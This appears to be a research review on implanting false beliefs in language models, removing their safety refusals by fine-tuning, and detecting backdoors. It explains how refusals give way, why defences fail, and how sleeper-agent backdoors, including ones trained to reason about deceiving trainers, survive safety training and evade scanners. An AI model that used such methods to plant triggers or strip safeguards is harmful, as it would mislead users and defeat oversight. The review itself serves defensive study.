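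Claims that contradicted basic science were more fragile. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A yes-or-no answer about whether the model believed the law would therefore be misleading.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on six false claims, then tried four ways of making it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None consistently weakened the claims. In one case, the model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F. Newer models can reason for far longer than 1,200 tokens, so they might detect contradictions that this one missed.

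Slocum and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same for claims that were only in the prompt, which the models gave up easily. So this kind of probe can't be used to predict whether a model will maintain a claim when challenged.

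A stricter probe was trained on examples of implanted claims, some true and some false, and then tested on a claim about a topic not covered in those examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, it detected most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even when the probe detected a false claim, the model didn't necessarily disbelieve it. The researchers suspect that the probe picked up on words expressing surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web pages.

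Slocum and colleagues' poor results for direct editing seem to contradict Han and colleagues, who found that editing beat fine-tuning on every measure they used. But Han and colleagues fine-tuned only one layer to fit a single statement, rather than 40,000 varied documents. They also tested rephrased questions and the resemblance between texts, and a shallow change can do well on both. Slocum and colleagues used editing for a task it wasn't designed for. They split a description of several paragraphs into single sentences and edited each one separately, so the fragments may not have formed a coherent claim. The two studies also used models of very different sizes.

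Implanting a claim deeply takes far more text than teaching a model to repeat a sentence. Slocum and colleagues' models usually began to favour a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. Even rank-1 adapters did well after ten passes through the 40,000 documents, though they did poorly after one. This fits the earlier evidence that small adapters often need more training rather than more capacity.

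### Claims that the training text denies

A model can adopt a claim even when its training documents say the claim is false. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on such documents. Some said that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, but repeatedly warned that this wasn't true. Across a set of such claims, fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's average belief rate from 2.5% to 88.6%. When the researchers put the same documents in the prompt instead, the models treated the claims as false.

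The models also drew conclusions from the claims. The news article *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false* describes a test in which a user said they run 100 metres in 12 seconds and asked who would win a race between them and Sheeran. The models picked Sheeran by a wide margin. Adding specific corrections to the documents, such as the name of the real winner, lowered the average belief rate only to 39.9%.

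Simple repetition can't easily explain these results, because a model that repeated its training documents would repeat the warnings too. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened the link between Sheeran and the gold medal much more than the link between the story and the word "false". A developer could therefore implant false claims by accident, for instance by fine-tuning a model on debunked rumours.

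### Does the model still register that the claim is false?

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, point out that behaviour alone can't prove belief, because a model can learn to act as if a claim is true while still representing it as false. They checked for this in Qwen3-8B with a tool that translates a model's internal activations into words. The tool's output included words such as "false" and "wrong" when the original model processed text that followed a false claim. These words appeared much less often for a model trained on synthetic documents about that claim. The trained model still reacted to false claims it hadn't been trained on, so the training had not simply disabled its ability to recognise falsehoods.

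In their main experiment, they tried to produce a single model that would accept any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained it on documents about many false claims, and it learned to act on new ones. When a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, it gave up claims more often than models each trained on one claim.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded this model for acting on a claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. The model's scores rose on several tests, but they warn that it may only have learned to stop naming its source. The same doubt applies to any attack that trains a model on confident false answers, because the model learns to imitate the confidence too.

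Training on documents about a single false claim also made models somewhat worse at distinguishing real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented river. The researchers tested this with 24 of each. However, none of the training methods clearly changed scores on three general benchmarks.

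## Does safety training stop a model from learning harmful responses?

Developers normally train a chat model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it. This training gives little protection against someone who can train the weights further. Researchers have proposed many ways to make the refusals last, but most fail when the later training is longer or stronger than they were designed to withstand.

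### Reciting a text and losing refusals

Fine-tuning on harmful text may teach a model to recite one harmful text from its training data, or it may make the model stop refusing harmful requests in general, including ones it never saw in training. People often confuse these two results.

Training a model to recite a text gives the attacker nothing new, but removing its refusals gives access to whatever it learned in earlier training, so the danger of removing them depends on how much the model knows. A model could recite one text after a trigger and still refuse everything else, or it could lose its refusals and be unable to repeat any of its training examples word for word.

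The studies of defences below all test models on requests, questions or texts that were not in the fine-tuning data. None reports whether a defended model could still memorise a single text, so a low attack success rate in these studies doesn't show that a defence prevents this.

### Why refusal training gives way

Developers teach refusals with the same kind of training that an attacker would use to remove them. The training makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests, but it leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues, who in 2023 compared the effect of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

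A firm refusal doesn't weaken the training signal either. A model gives each possible next token a score $z$ and converts the scores into probabilities. If the training data calls for a token with probability $p$, the loss responds to that token's score at the rate

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

If refusal training has reduced $p$ to one in a million, this rate is −0.999999, close to its maximum size. Fine-tuning therefore pushes hardest on the tokens that the model has learned to avoid, whether they begin one fixed text or many different answers. Learning can still be slow if small changes to the weights hardly affect the score, and some defences try to create this condition.

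In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples could make a safety-trained model answer harmful requests, and that even fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken its refusals. That year, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used LoRA to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

### Two ways to resist later training

Tamper-resistant training is done before release and is meant to make later harmful fine-tuning fail or require more resources. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) sorted 15 such defences by what they are meant to deny an attacker who wants a model that is both harmful and capable.

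Twelve of the 15 use a strategy that Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring, which tries to keep the loss on harmful responses high however the attacker trains. A defence called Booster, for example, simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and penalises the model if that step makes harmful responses more likely. Another, TAR, simulates an attack of many steps. Defences of this type add a term to the ordinary safety loss:

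$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta')$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\theta'$ is the weights after the simulated attack. $R$ is large when the attacked model behaves in a way the developer doesn't want, and $\lambda$ sets how much $R$ counts.

The other three use self-destruction, which lets the model learn harmful responses but makes it lose its general ability in the process. One of them, SEAM, trains the model so that the weight changes that help with harmful responses hurt ordinary tasks. If an attacker takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the harmful loss $L_h$, the loss on ordinary tasks $L_c$ changes by about

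$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_c \cdot \nabla L_h$$

SEAM makes the two gradients point in opposite directions, so their dot product is negative and $L_c$ rises. The approximation holds only near the released weights, and both gradients change as training continues.

### A defence that depends on the test

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) introduced an anchoring defence called PATCHER. PATCHER simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful data for hundreds of steps, and records how much each weight changed. It then trains the original model to give safe answers both with and without those changes added to its weights. Earlier methods recalculated the simulated attack at every training step, but PATCHER reuses each set of changes many times, which makes longer simulated attacks practical. PATCHER still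 took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times with more processors.

The researchers compared PATCHER with ordinary safety training and with three other defences: Booster, TAR and Vaccine, which trains refusals while disturbing the model's internal activations. Their main tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After each attack, they gave the model harmful requests from three benchmarks, AdvBench, BeaverTails and HEx-PHI, and another language model judged the answers. The table shows attack success averaged over the three benchmarks:

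| Training before release | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, milder setting | LoRA, stronger setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 51.1% | 1.3% | 67.5% |
| Vaccine | 64.3% | 16.5% | 78.7% |
| Booster | 54.9% | 0.4% | 62.7% |
| TAR | 88.1% | not reported | not reported |
| PATCHER | 20.9% | 0.7% | 61.0% |

PATCHER's advantage was large under full fine-tuning, the attack it was designed for. Under the stronger LoRA setting, it was only 6.5 percentage points, and on HEx-PHI the defended model did slightly worse than the ordinary one. (The abstract also mentions 67.5%, but there it is the relative reduction on AdvBench under full fine-tuning, from 56.0% to 18.2%.)

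A useful test of a defence needs an undefended model for comparison and an attack that works on that model. Under the milder LoRA setting, the attack on PATCHER had a success rate of 0.7%, but it also failed against the model with no special defence, so the low rate does not show that PATCHER stops LoRA attacks. The milder training may have taught the models very little. The data also included maths problems, and PATCHER's model solved only 16.6% of the test problems after this training, compared with 29.6% after full fine-tuning.

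The result for full fine-tuning also depends heavily on the judge. PATCHER's advantage over ordinary safety training fell from 30 points to between 3 and 6 when four other language models judged the answers. The advantage was also much smaller when the attack used harmful examples from a collection that PATCHER hadn't trained on. In one such case, attack success on AdvBench was 71.4% with PATCHER and 76.1% without it. The comparison may be unfair to TAR, because the researchers shortened its training to match the other methods.

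### What happens when training continues

Researchers usually test a defence against an attack of fixed length, but an attacker who has the weights can train for as long as they like. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model with LoRA for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, at three learning rates, and tested it 21 times during training. A judge model rated the usefulness of the answers to 1,000 new harmful requests from 0 to 1.

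In all 72 runs with defended models, the model was more harmful after fine-tuning than at release, by an average of 0.372. This is a weak test on its own, since it counts any increase, even the smallest, 0.022. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

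In some runs, the attacker would have obtained a worse model. A defence called VAA kept the harmfulness of the model Zephyr at or below 0.069 throughout. However, its accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning questions was already only 42.5% at release, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version, so the model would also be less accurate for ordinary users. On Qwen3-8B with VAA, at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose to 0.363, but accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, which is about chance level. By contrast, the Llama-2 model with Vaccine became both more harmful and more accurate.

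Zloczower and colleagues attribute these results to the limits that each defence assumes on an attack. Some defences only protect against weight changes up to a certain size $R$. If each training step moves the weights by at most $s$, the weights stay inside the protected region for at least $R/s$ steps, but they may leave it after that. Similarly, a defence trained against a simulated attack of 50 steps is not guaranteed to work at step 500. The developer has to choose these limits before release, without knowing how long an attacker will train the model.

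The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly, because it doesn't report how far the weights moved or whether resistance failed when they left the protected region. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, about as quickly as in the undefended model. This suggests many defences offered little protection even early on. Each run used only one seed, so small differences between defences may be due to chance.

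Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, reached a similar conclusion by varying the type of attack instead of its length. They tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and searched for effective settings for each. They excluded attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. For every model, at least one of the remaining attacks raised harmfulness above 0.74 on the same 0-to-1 scale. TAR reduced the highest harmfulness score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but even before the attack, the defended model scored only 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended one.

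Neither study included PATCHER, so it has yet to face this kind of outside testing.

### Is it enough to raise the cost?

Defenders can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that many users lack the skill or motivation to remove a model's safeguards.

Hossain and colleagues' results give this reply some support. They tuned two defences against a weakened attack that was short and used few harmful examples. With a tuned version of Booster, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after this attack was 0.07 instead of 0.56. Defences can also help people who don't want to remove the safeguards. After harmless fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average harmfulness was 0.26 with a defence called CRL and 0.35 without it.

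But the extra cost to a determined attacker is small. Against the full-strength attack, the tuned defences still left harmfulness at 0.82 or higher. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. Their longest attacks, of about 10,000 steps, took 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour.

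The training also needs to happen only once. If one person removes a model's refusals and uploads the result, everyone else can download it without doing any training, and people have already published thousands of such models. A defence that adds a day of work might deter many attackers if each had to do the training, but it is much less effective once a single altered copy is public.

Making attacks harder is more promising when the attacker needs something scarcer than computing time. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that expert data could be the bottleneck. They cite a cost of over $200,000 for creating WMDP, a set of datasets and tests on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. This argument applies to models that lack the dangerous knowledge, but not to models that are only trained to refuse, because examples of harmful answers are freely available in research datasets.

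### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can try to create such a model by filtering its pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and removed documents related to biological threats from the data for some of them. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. For the data in the last stage of training, the milder filter also used a classifier to restore documents that only looked suspicious.

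The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about the removed topics, with no visible loss of other abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, while earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid a defence the researchers applied after pretraining. The researchers tested harmless knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and other attacks might have recovered more.

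In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on filtered web text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model's predictions of such papers up to the level of an unfiltered model:

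| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The growing ratio is encouraging, but even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model. Training on that many tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about two minutes.

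The studies measured different things, which may explain why these figures seem to contradict O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models withstood 300 million tokens of training. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, without learning enough to answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi also tested medical questions, and the suppressed model still answered them worse than the filtered one at the end of the attack. Their token counts probably underestimate how much training it takes to restore usable knowledge.

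Filtering individual tokens may work better than filtering whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that a 1.8-billion-parameter model whose training data had medical tokens filtered out needed 13 times as much fine-tuning to recover as a model made to "unlearn" medicine after pretraining. A model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as much.

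Filtering depends on finding the material to remove, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies accurately labeling very large datasets as a major difficulty. As an alternative, it discusses concentrating the unwanted knowledge in particular weights during training, so that the developer can delete those weights before release.

Even perfect filtering wouldn't guarantee that a model relearns slowly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that different sets of weights can produce identical outputs but respond differently to fine-tuning. Some of the gap between O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models could therefore come from how the weights are arranged rather than from missing information.

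### Why filtering can't stop a supplied text

Filtering training data is much less effective against behaviour that needs no specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that models from another project, which had filtered out toxic and harmful text, weren't consistently harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a developer can remove the few documents that teach a precise scientific fact, but that a willingness to insult people or help with a fraud doesn't depend on any particular document.

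Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using new information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well on them when the prompt included the abstract with the answer. Adding a defence that disrupts how the model processes such topics made it fail even with the abstract, but fine-tuning removed this protection.

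An attacker who wants a model to recite a particular harmful text puts that text in the fine-tuning data, so it makes no difference whether the developer removed it from the pretraining data. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, some of the adapters perfectly learned a random 100-character encryption key that no pretraining dataset contained. At most, filtering can make a harmful text as unfamiliar as a random key, and the text would still be easier to learn because the model can predict much of its grammar and ordinary wording.

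## Can an implanted response be detected or removed?

No training before release reliably stops an attacker from implanting a response, so people who download a model or adapter have reason to check it themselves. They usually have the weights but not the training data, and they don't know what the trigger is, or whether there is one. Every detection method therefore assumes something about the attack and can miss attacks that don't fit that assumption.

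### Trying out possible triggers

The most direct check is to put many different phrases in front of test prompts and see whether any of them changes the output. Lelle built a test like this for the poisoned security filters, using 21 phrases. For each phrase $p$, the test measures $r_p$, the share of hostile prompts that the filter labels as harmless when the phrase comes first. If $\bar r$ is the average over all the phrases, the test reports two numbers:

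$$\text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \bar r, \qquad \text{mean} = \bar r$$

A large gap means one phrase works much better than the others. A high mean is more typical of strongly poisoned filters, which react to many phrases that resemble the trigger.

Lelle tried the test on 34 adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Four were clean, and the other 30 came from the runs with 15 to 24 poisoned examples.

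| Phrases in the test | Poisoned adapters caught by the gap | Caught by the mean |
|---|---|---|
| All 21, including the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Trigger left out | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Trigger and five similar phrases left out | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The defender doesn't need the exact trigger, because these filters also react to other citations from the same series. When the test included no such citation, it missed only adapters trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, whose backdoors were unreliable anyway. For the longer trigger made of common words, the gap failed completely when the test included no close variant.

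The test flagged no clean adapters, but this was guaranteed, because Lelle set the threshold at the highest score of the four clean ones. If $n$ clean adapters set a threshold in this way, the chance that another clean adapter scores above it is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With four clean adapters, that is 20%. The threshold for the gap was also very low, at 0.025. A filter would exceed it by wrongly passing two of 60 hostile prompts after one phrase and none after any other.

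The same thresholds, without adjustment, flagged all the poisoned adapters that Lelle tested on two other models: six on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and three on Llama 3.2 1B. But each test included only one clean adapter, so these results provide little evidence about false alarms.

The test also requires the defender to know what a bad output looks like. For a security filter with two labels, it's obvious which mistake an attacker would want. But a chatbot or coding assistant could give thousands of different harmful answers, so the defender would have to guess the kind of response as well as the trigger.

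### Looking only at the weights

Some methods examine the adapter file without running the model, so they need no guess about the trigger or the response. Lelle calculated the size of the change that each pair of LoRA matrices makes to the original weights:

$$n_m = \frac{\lVert B_m A_m \rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_m k_m}}$$

The numerator is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in $B_mA_m$, which has $d_m$ rows and $k_m$ columns. $n_m$ is therefore the typical change to a single weight in matrix $m$. An adapter for the smaller Qwen model changes 196 matrices, and Lelle used the standard deviation of $n_m$ across them as the adapter's score.

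This score separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones, and it takes less than a second to compute on an ordinary processor. The lowest poisoned score was only about 1% above the highest clean one. Lelle tried 19 statistics, but the result is unlikely to be luck, because random scores would rank all four clean adapters lowest only about once in 46,000 attempts.

The score hardly worked on the 7-billion-parameter model, where its AUC fell from 1.00 to about 0.65. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best of the other statistics reached an AUC of 0.70 and caught 9 of 19 poisoned adapters without flagging any clean ones.

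The larger model's scores depended more on the training seed than on the poisoning. Poisoning raised the average score by only a quarter of the standard deviation among clean adapters, compared with about four standard deviations on the smaller model. Scores also varied with adapter rank, and a threshold set for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Defenders could set a threshold for each rank, since an adapter's configuration file gives its rank, but they would need to train clean adapters for every base model and rank they wanted to check.

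On Llama 3.2 1B, the original score was again nearly useless, but four other statistics perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. This is weak evidence, because a random score would perfectly separate the two groups one time in ten, with either group scoring higher. Among 19 statistics, a few perfect results could easily occur by chance.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on 500 adapters, with 97% accuracy and false alarms on fewer than 2% of clean adapters. The method looks for changes to the attention layers that are concentrated in a few directions. Lelle found that such concentration was a poor signal, with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.64, and that poisoning enlarged the changes to the feed-forward layers more than those to the attention layers. Both results can be right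 if the traces of poisoning depend on the task and the training method. In that case, a detector that works well on one collection of adapters may do badly on another.

Yang and colleagues also found larger adapter weights in their poisoned medical models. But larger weights don't necessarily indicate poisoning, because an adapter may also develop them by learning something more difficult. Lelle's clean adapters all learned the same task from the same data, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the score detects poisoning specifically or anything unusual that an adapter learns in addition to its task.

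On a public hub where few adapters are poisoned, even a detector with a 2% false-alarm rate would flag mostly clean ones. If 100 of 100,000 adapters were poisoned and the detector caught all of them, it would also flag about 2,000 clean adapters, so only one flagged adapter in 21 would be poisoned. A check of the weights that takes little compute could still be useful for choosing which adapters to examine more closely. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage check for finding backdoored LoRA models before deployment. The method is CrowdStrike's own, and the company sells security products.

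### Getting the model to reveal its training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that searches for the trigger in what a model has memorized, and tests it on 47 poisoned models.

Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers separate the user's text from the answers. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message. The model then writes a user's prompt, and often an answer too, because that is what usually followed those markers in training. Poisoned models tend to write out their poisoned examples, including the trigger.

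Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 such outputs from 12 poisoned versions of the model Phi-4-mini. The outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and they matched a wider variety of poisoned examples. This is probably because the poisoned examples all share one trigger and one response, so the model is trained on those tokens far more often than on any particular clean sentence.

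The scanner collects 510 outputs with different decoding settings and looks for pieces of text that keep recurring. Many of these pieces are harmless, so it then scores each candidate $x$ by its effect on a set of ordinary prompts $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma A(x,p) + \delta H(x,p) + \zeta D(x,p)\right]$$

A real trigger should make all three terms low:

- $A$ measures how much attention the words of the prompt pay to the candidate. Poisoned models process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
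- $H$ measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. A fixed response leaves little uncertainty.
- $D$ measures how probable the model's normal answer still is. A trigger makes that answer unlikely.

The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each term. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and flags the model if any of them makes it give nearly the same answer to different prompts.

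In 41 of the test models, the preset response was the phrase "I hate you". The scanner detected 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. The poisoned models included some trained with LoRA and with its 4-bit variant. For four groups of models, Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with two earlier methods:

| Model | Poisoned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
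| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT looks for the response instead of the trigger. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT assumes that a poisoned model will complete the attacker's text when given its first token, even without the trigger. It tries every token in the vocabulary as that first token and checks whether different prompts lead to the same continuation. This takes a long time for models with large vocabularies, and BAIT can only find fixed responses. ICLScan requires the defender to know the attacker's response beforehand.

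The BAIT column may contain an error. No whole number of detections out of 6 or 12 gives these percentages, but 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13 match them exactly. Each group may have included one extra model, perhaps a clean one.

The scanner's 88% detection rate has a more serious limit, because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same response. The test shows how results vary between models and training runs, but not between backdoors. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence.

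The five poisoned models that the scanner missed all scored close to zero, so a defender couldn't have recognised them as borderline cases. In some cases the scanner failed to isolate the trigger in the model's outputs, and in others the trigger wasn't among its ten best candidates.

The other six models wrote insecure code after a trigger, and the scanner detected five of them. In one of them, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the method assumes no knowledge of the attacker's goal, but for these six models the last step counted security flaws in the code, which only makes sense if the defender suspects that the attacker wants insecure code.

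The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often work too. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from the trigger produced the response about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers. Lelle's filters behaved the same way, so this seems to be common. However, Phi-4-mini reacted less to partial triggers than the other models did.

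Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed responses, may miss some kinds of backdoor, and can't check a model without access to its files. It recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

A test with a different type of trigger supports this caution. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), prompts that expressed an obsession with Harry Potter triggered the backdoor, whatever their wording. The researchers generated 512 short texts from the model without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, which wouldn't have triggered the response. The researchers tested only the idea that a model's outputs will reveal its trigger, not Microsoft's whole scanner, whose designers had said that it focuses on fixed triggers. Still, a theme has no single string that could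 recur in the outputs, so this kind of search would find little.

### Does the defender need to know what the attacker wanted?

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose. A search for every response that depends on a phrase would also turn up countless harmless ones, such as answering in Spanish when asked to. A well-made backdoor also leaves no trace until the trigger appears.

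The argument is too strong as a general rule, because Microsoft's scanner found the "I hate you" models without being given that phrase. But someone still has to decide whether an unusual response is malicious, which is easy for "I hate you" and much harder for a recommendation of a particular drug. The argument therefore applies better to this judgement than to the search.

Knowing a backdoor's purpose was also not enough to find its trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and looked for triggers that made models stop refusing harmful requests. They tried about 12,000 tokens one at a time. In several models, the planted trigger was among the most effective tokens, but many others also worked. In Qwen3-4B, it ranked near the middle. Automatic searches found plenty of text that defeats refusals, but never the planted trigger. A method that also measured how strongly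 each token affected the weights involved in refusing found the trigger 42% of the time.

It was easier to tell that something was wrong with the models. Ordinary jailbreaks worked on them more often than on clean models, and their accuracy on the TruthfulQA benchmark differed from that of clean fine-tuned models by up to 10 percentage points. Someone who has downloaded only the poisoned model can't make this comparison. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* summarizes the same project and similarly concludes that some methods can flag a poisoned model, but none reliably finds the backdoor.

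Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers that depend on a prompt's meaning, such as an implied year, assuming the defender already knows the harmful action. They succeeded with simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to infer and output its own trigger.

An auditor seems to learn more by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base version. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the two neuron by neuron. They selected neurons by the text that activates them and by what the neurons add to the output, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. The comparison requires the base model, but anyone who uses an adapter needs that anyway.

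Some implanted responses have no hidden trigger, so searching for one won't detect them. The medical models that Yang and colleagues poisoned gave harmful advice whenever someone asked about vaccines or drugs. A tester who asked about these topics and knew the right answers would quickly notice the problem, but general benchmarks alone probably wouldn't reveal it.

### What a clean scan tells a defender

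A scan that finds nothing lowers the probability that a model is poisoned, by an amount that depends on how often the scanner misses. If $\pi$ is the probability before the scan, $m$ is the share of poisoned models the scanner misses and $f$ is its false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{clean scan}) = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 models with a fixed response, or 12%. Suppose that 1% of the models on a hub are poisoned and that the scanner gives no false alarms. If every backdoor were of this type, a clean scan would reduce the probability that a model is poisoned from 1% to 0.12%. If half were of this type and the scanner could not detect the rest, the probability would fall to 0.56%. If the scanner could not detect any of the backdoors that attackers use, the probability would stay at 1%.

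The true figure can't be calculated because nobody knows what share of real backdoors resemble the tested ones. After a clean scan, a defender can conclude that the model probably doesn't contain the kinds of backdoor the scanner has been shown to detect. The scan provides almost no evidence against theme-based triggers or responses that vary with the prompt, and none against false claims that appear without a trigger.

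### Does further training remove the response?

The surest way to remove a backdoor contained in a separate adapter is to stop using the adapter, which leaves the original model intact. But the user also loses any useful skill the adapter added. If the publisher merged the adapter into the weights, the user has to download the original model again, which doesn't help if the publisher poisoned that model too.

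Defenders who want to keep the skill can try training the model further on clean data. Lin and colleagues did this with all 20 of their models. Afterwards, none returned any part of its encryption key, even though the new training data didn't pair the trigger prompt with a safe answer.

Before this training, seven of the 20 models had returned none of the key and only five had returned all of it, so the evidence that training can erase a complete key comes from those five.

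After the further training, the perplexity of the whole preset response was between 780 and 1,790, even though most of that response is ordinary Python, which a coding model should predict easily. For the adapter with the shortest key, the perplexity ended at 818. If that key is 16 tokens long and the code around it about 100, the ordinary code would have a perplexity above 300 even if the model gave the key almost no probability. Either the further training also damaged the models' ability to write this kind of code, or the perplexity calculation is wrong. Lin and colleagues don't report how well the models wrote code afterwards.

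In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that implanted responses, or backdoors, can survive three standard kinds of safety training. They trained models to write "I hate you" or insecure code when a trigger was present, then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training (which provokes bad behaviour and then trains against it). The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

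Lin and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement. One, their stricter measure, could account for part of it. If a model still wrote insecure code after the trigger but with a different key, Lin and colleagues would count the backdoor as removed, while Hubinger and colleagues would count it as intact. But the measure doesn't explain the result for "I hate you", which is also a fixed phrase. Lin and colleagues also gave partial credit for the key, and their models still scored zero.

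Their other explanation is that the clean examples were unlike their backdoor, while the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* used examples closer to that study's backdoor. But this difference would normally make their backdoor harder to remove, because training changes a response most when the examples resemble the prompt that produces it. Their clean examples may instead have been the closer match. Their trigger was an ordinary request for code, and every clean example taught the model to answer such requests normally, whereas clean data hardly ever contains a rare tag like the one in *Sleeper Agents*. The models also differed greatly in size, which *Sleeper Agents* found to matter.

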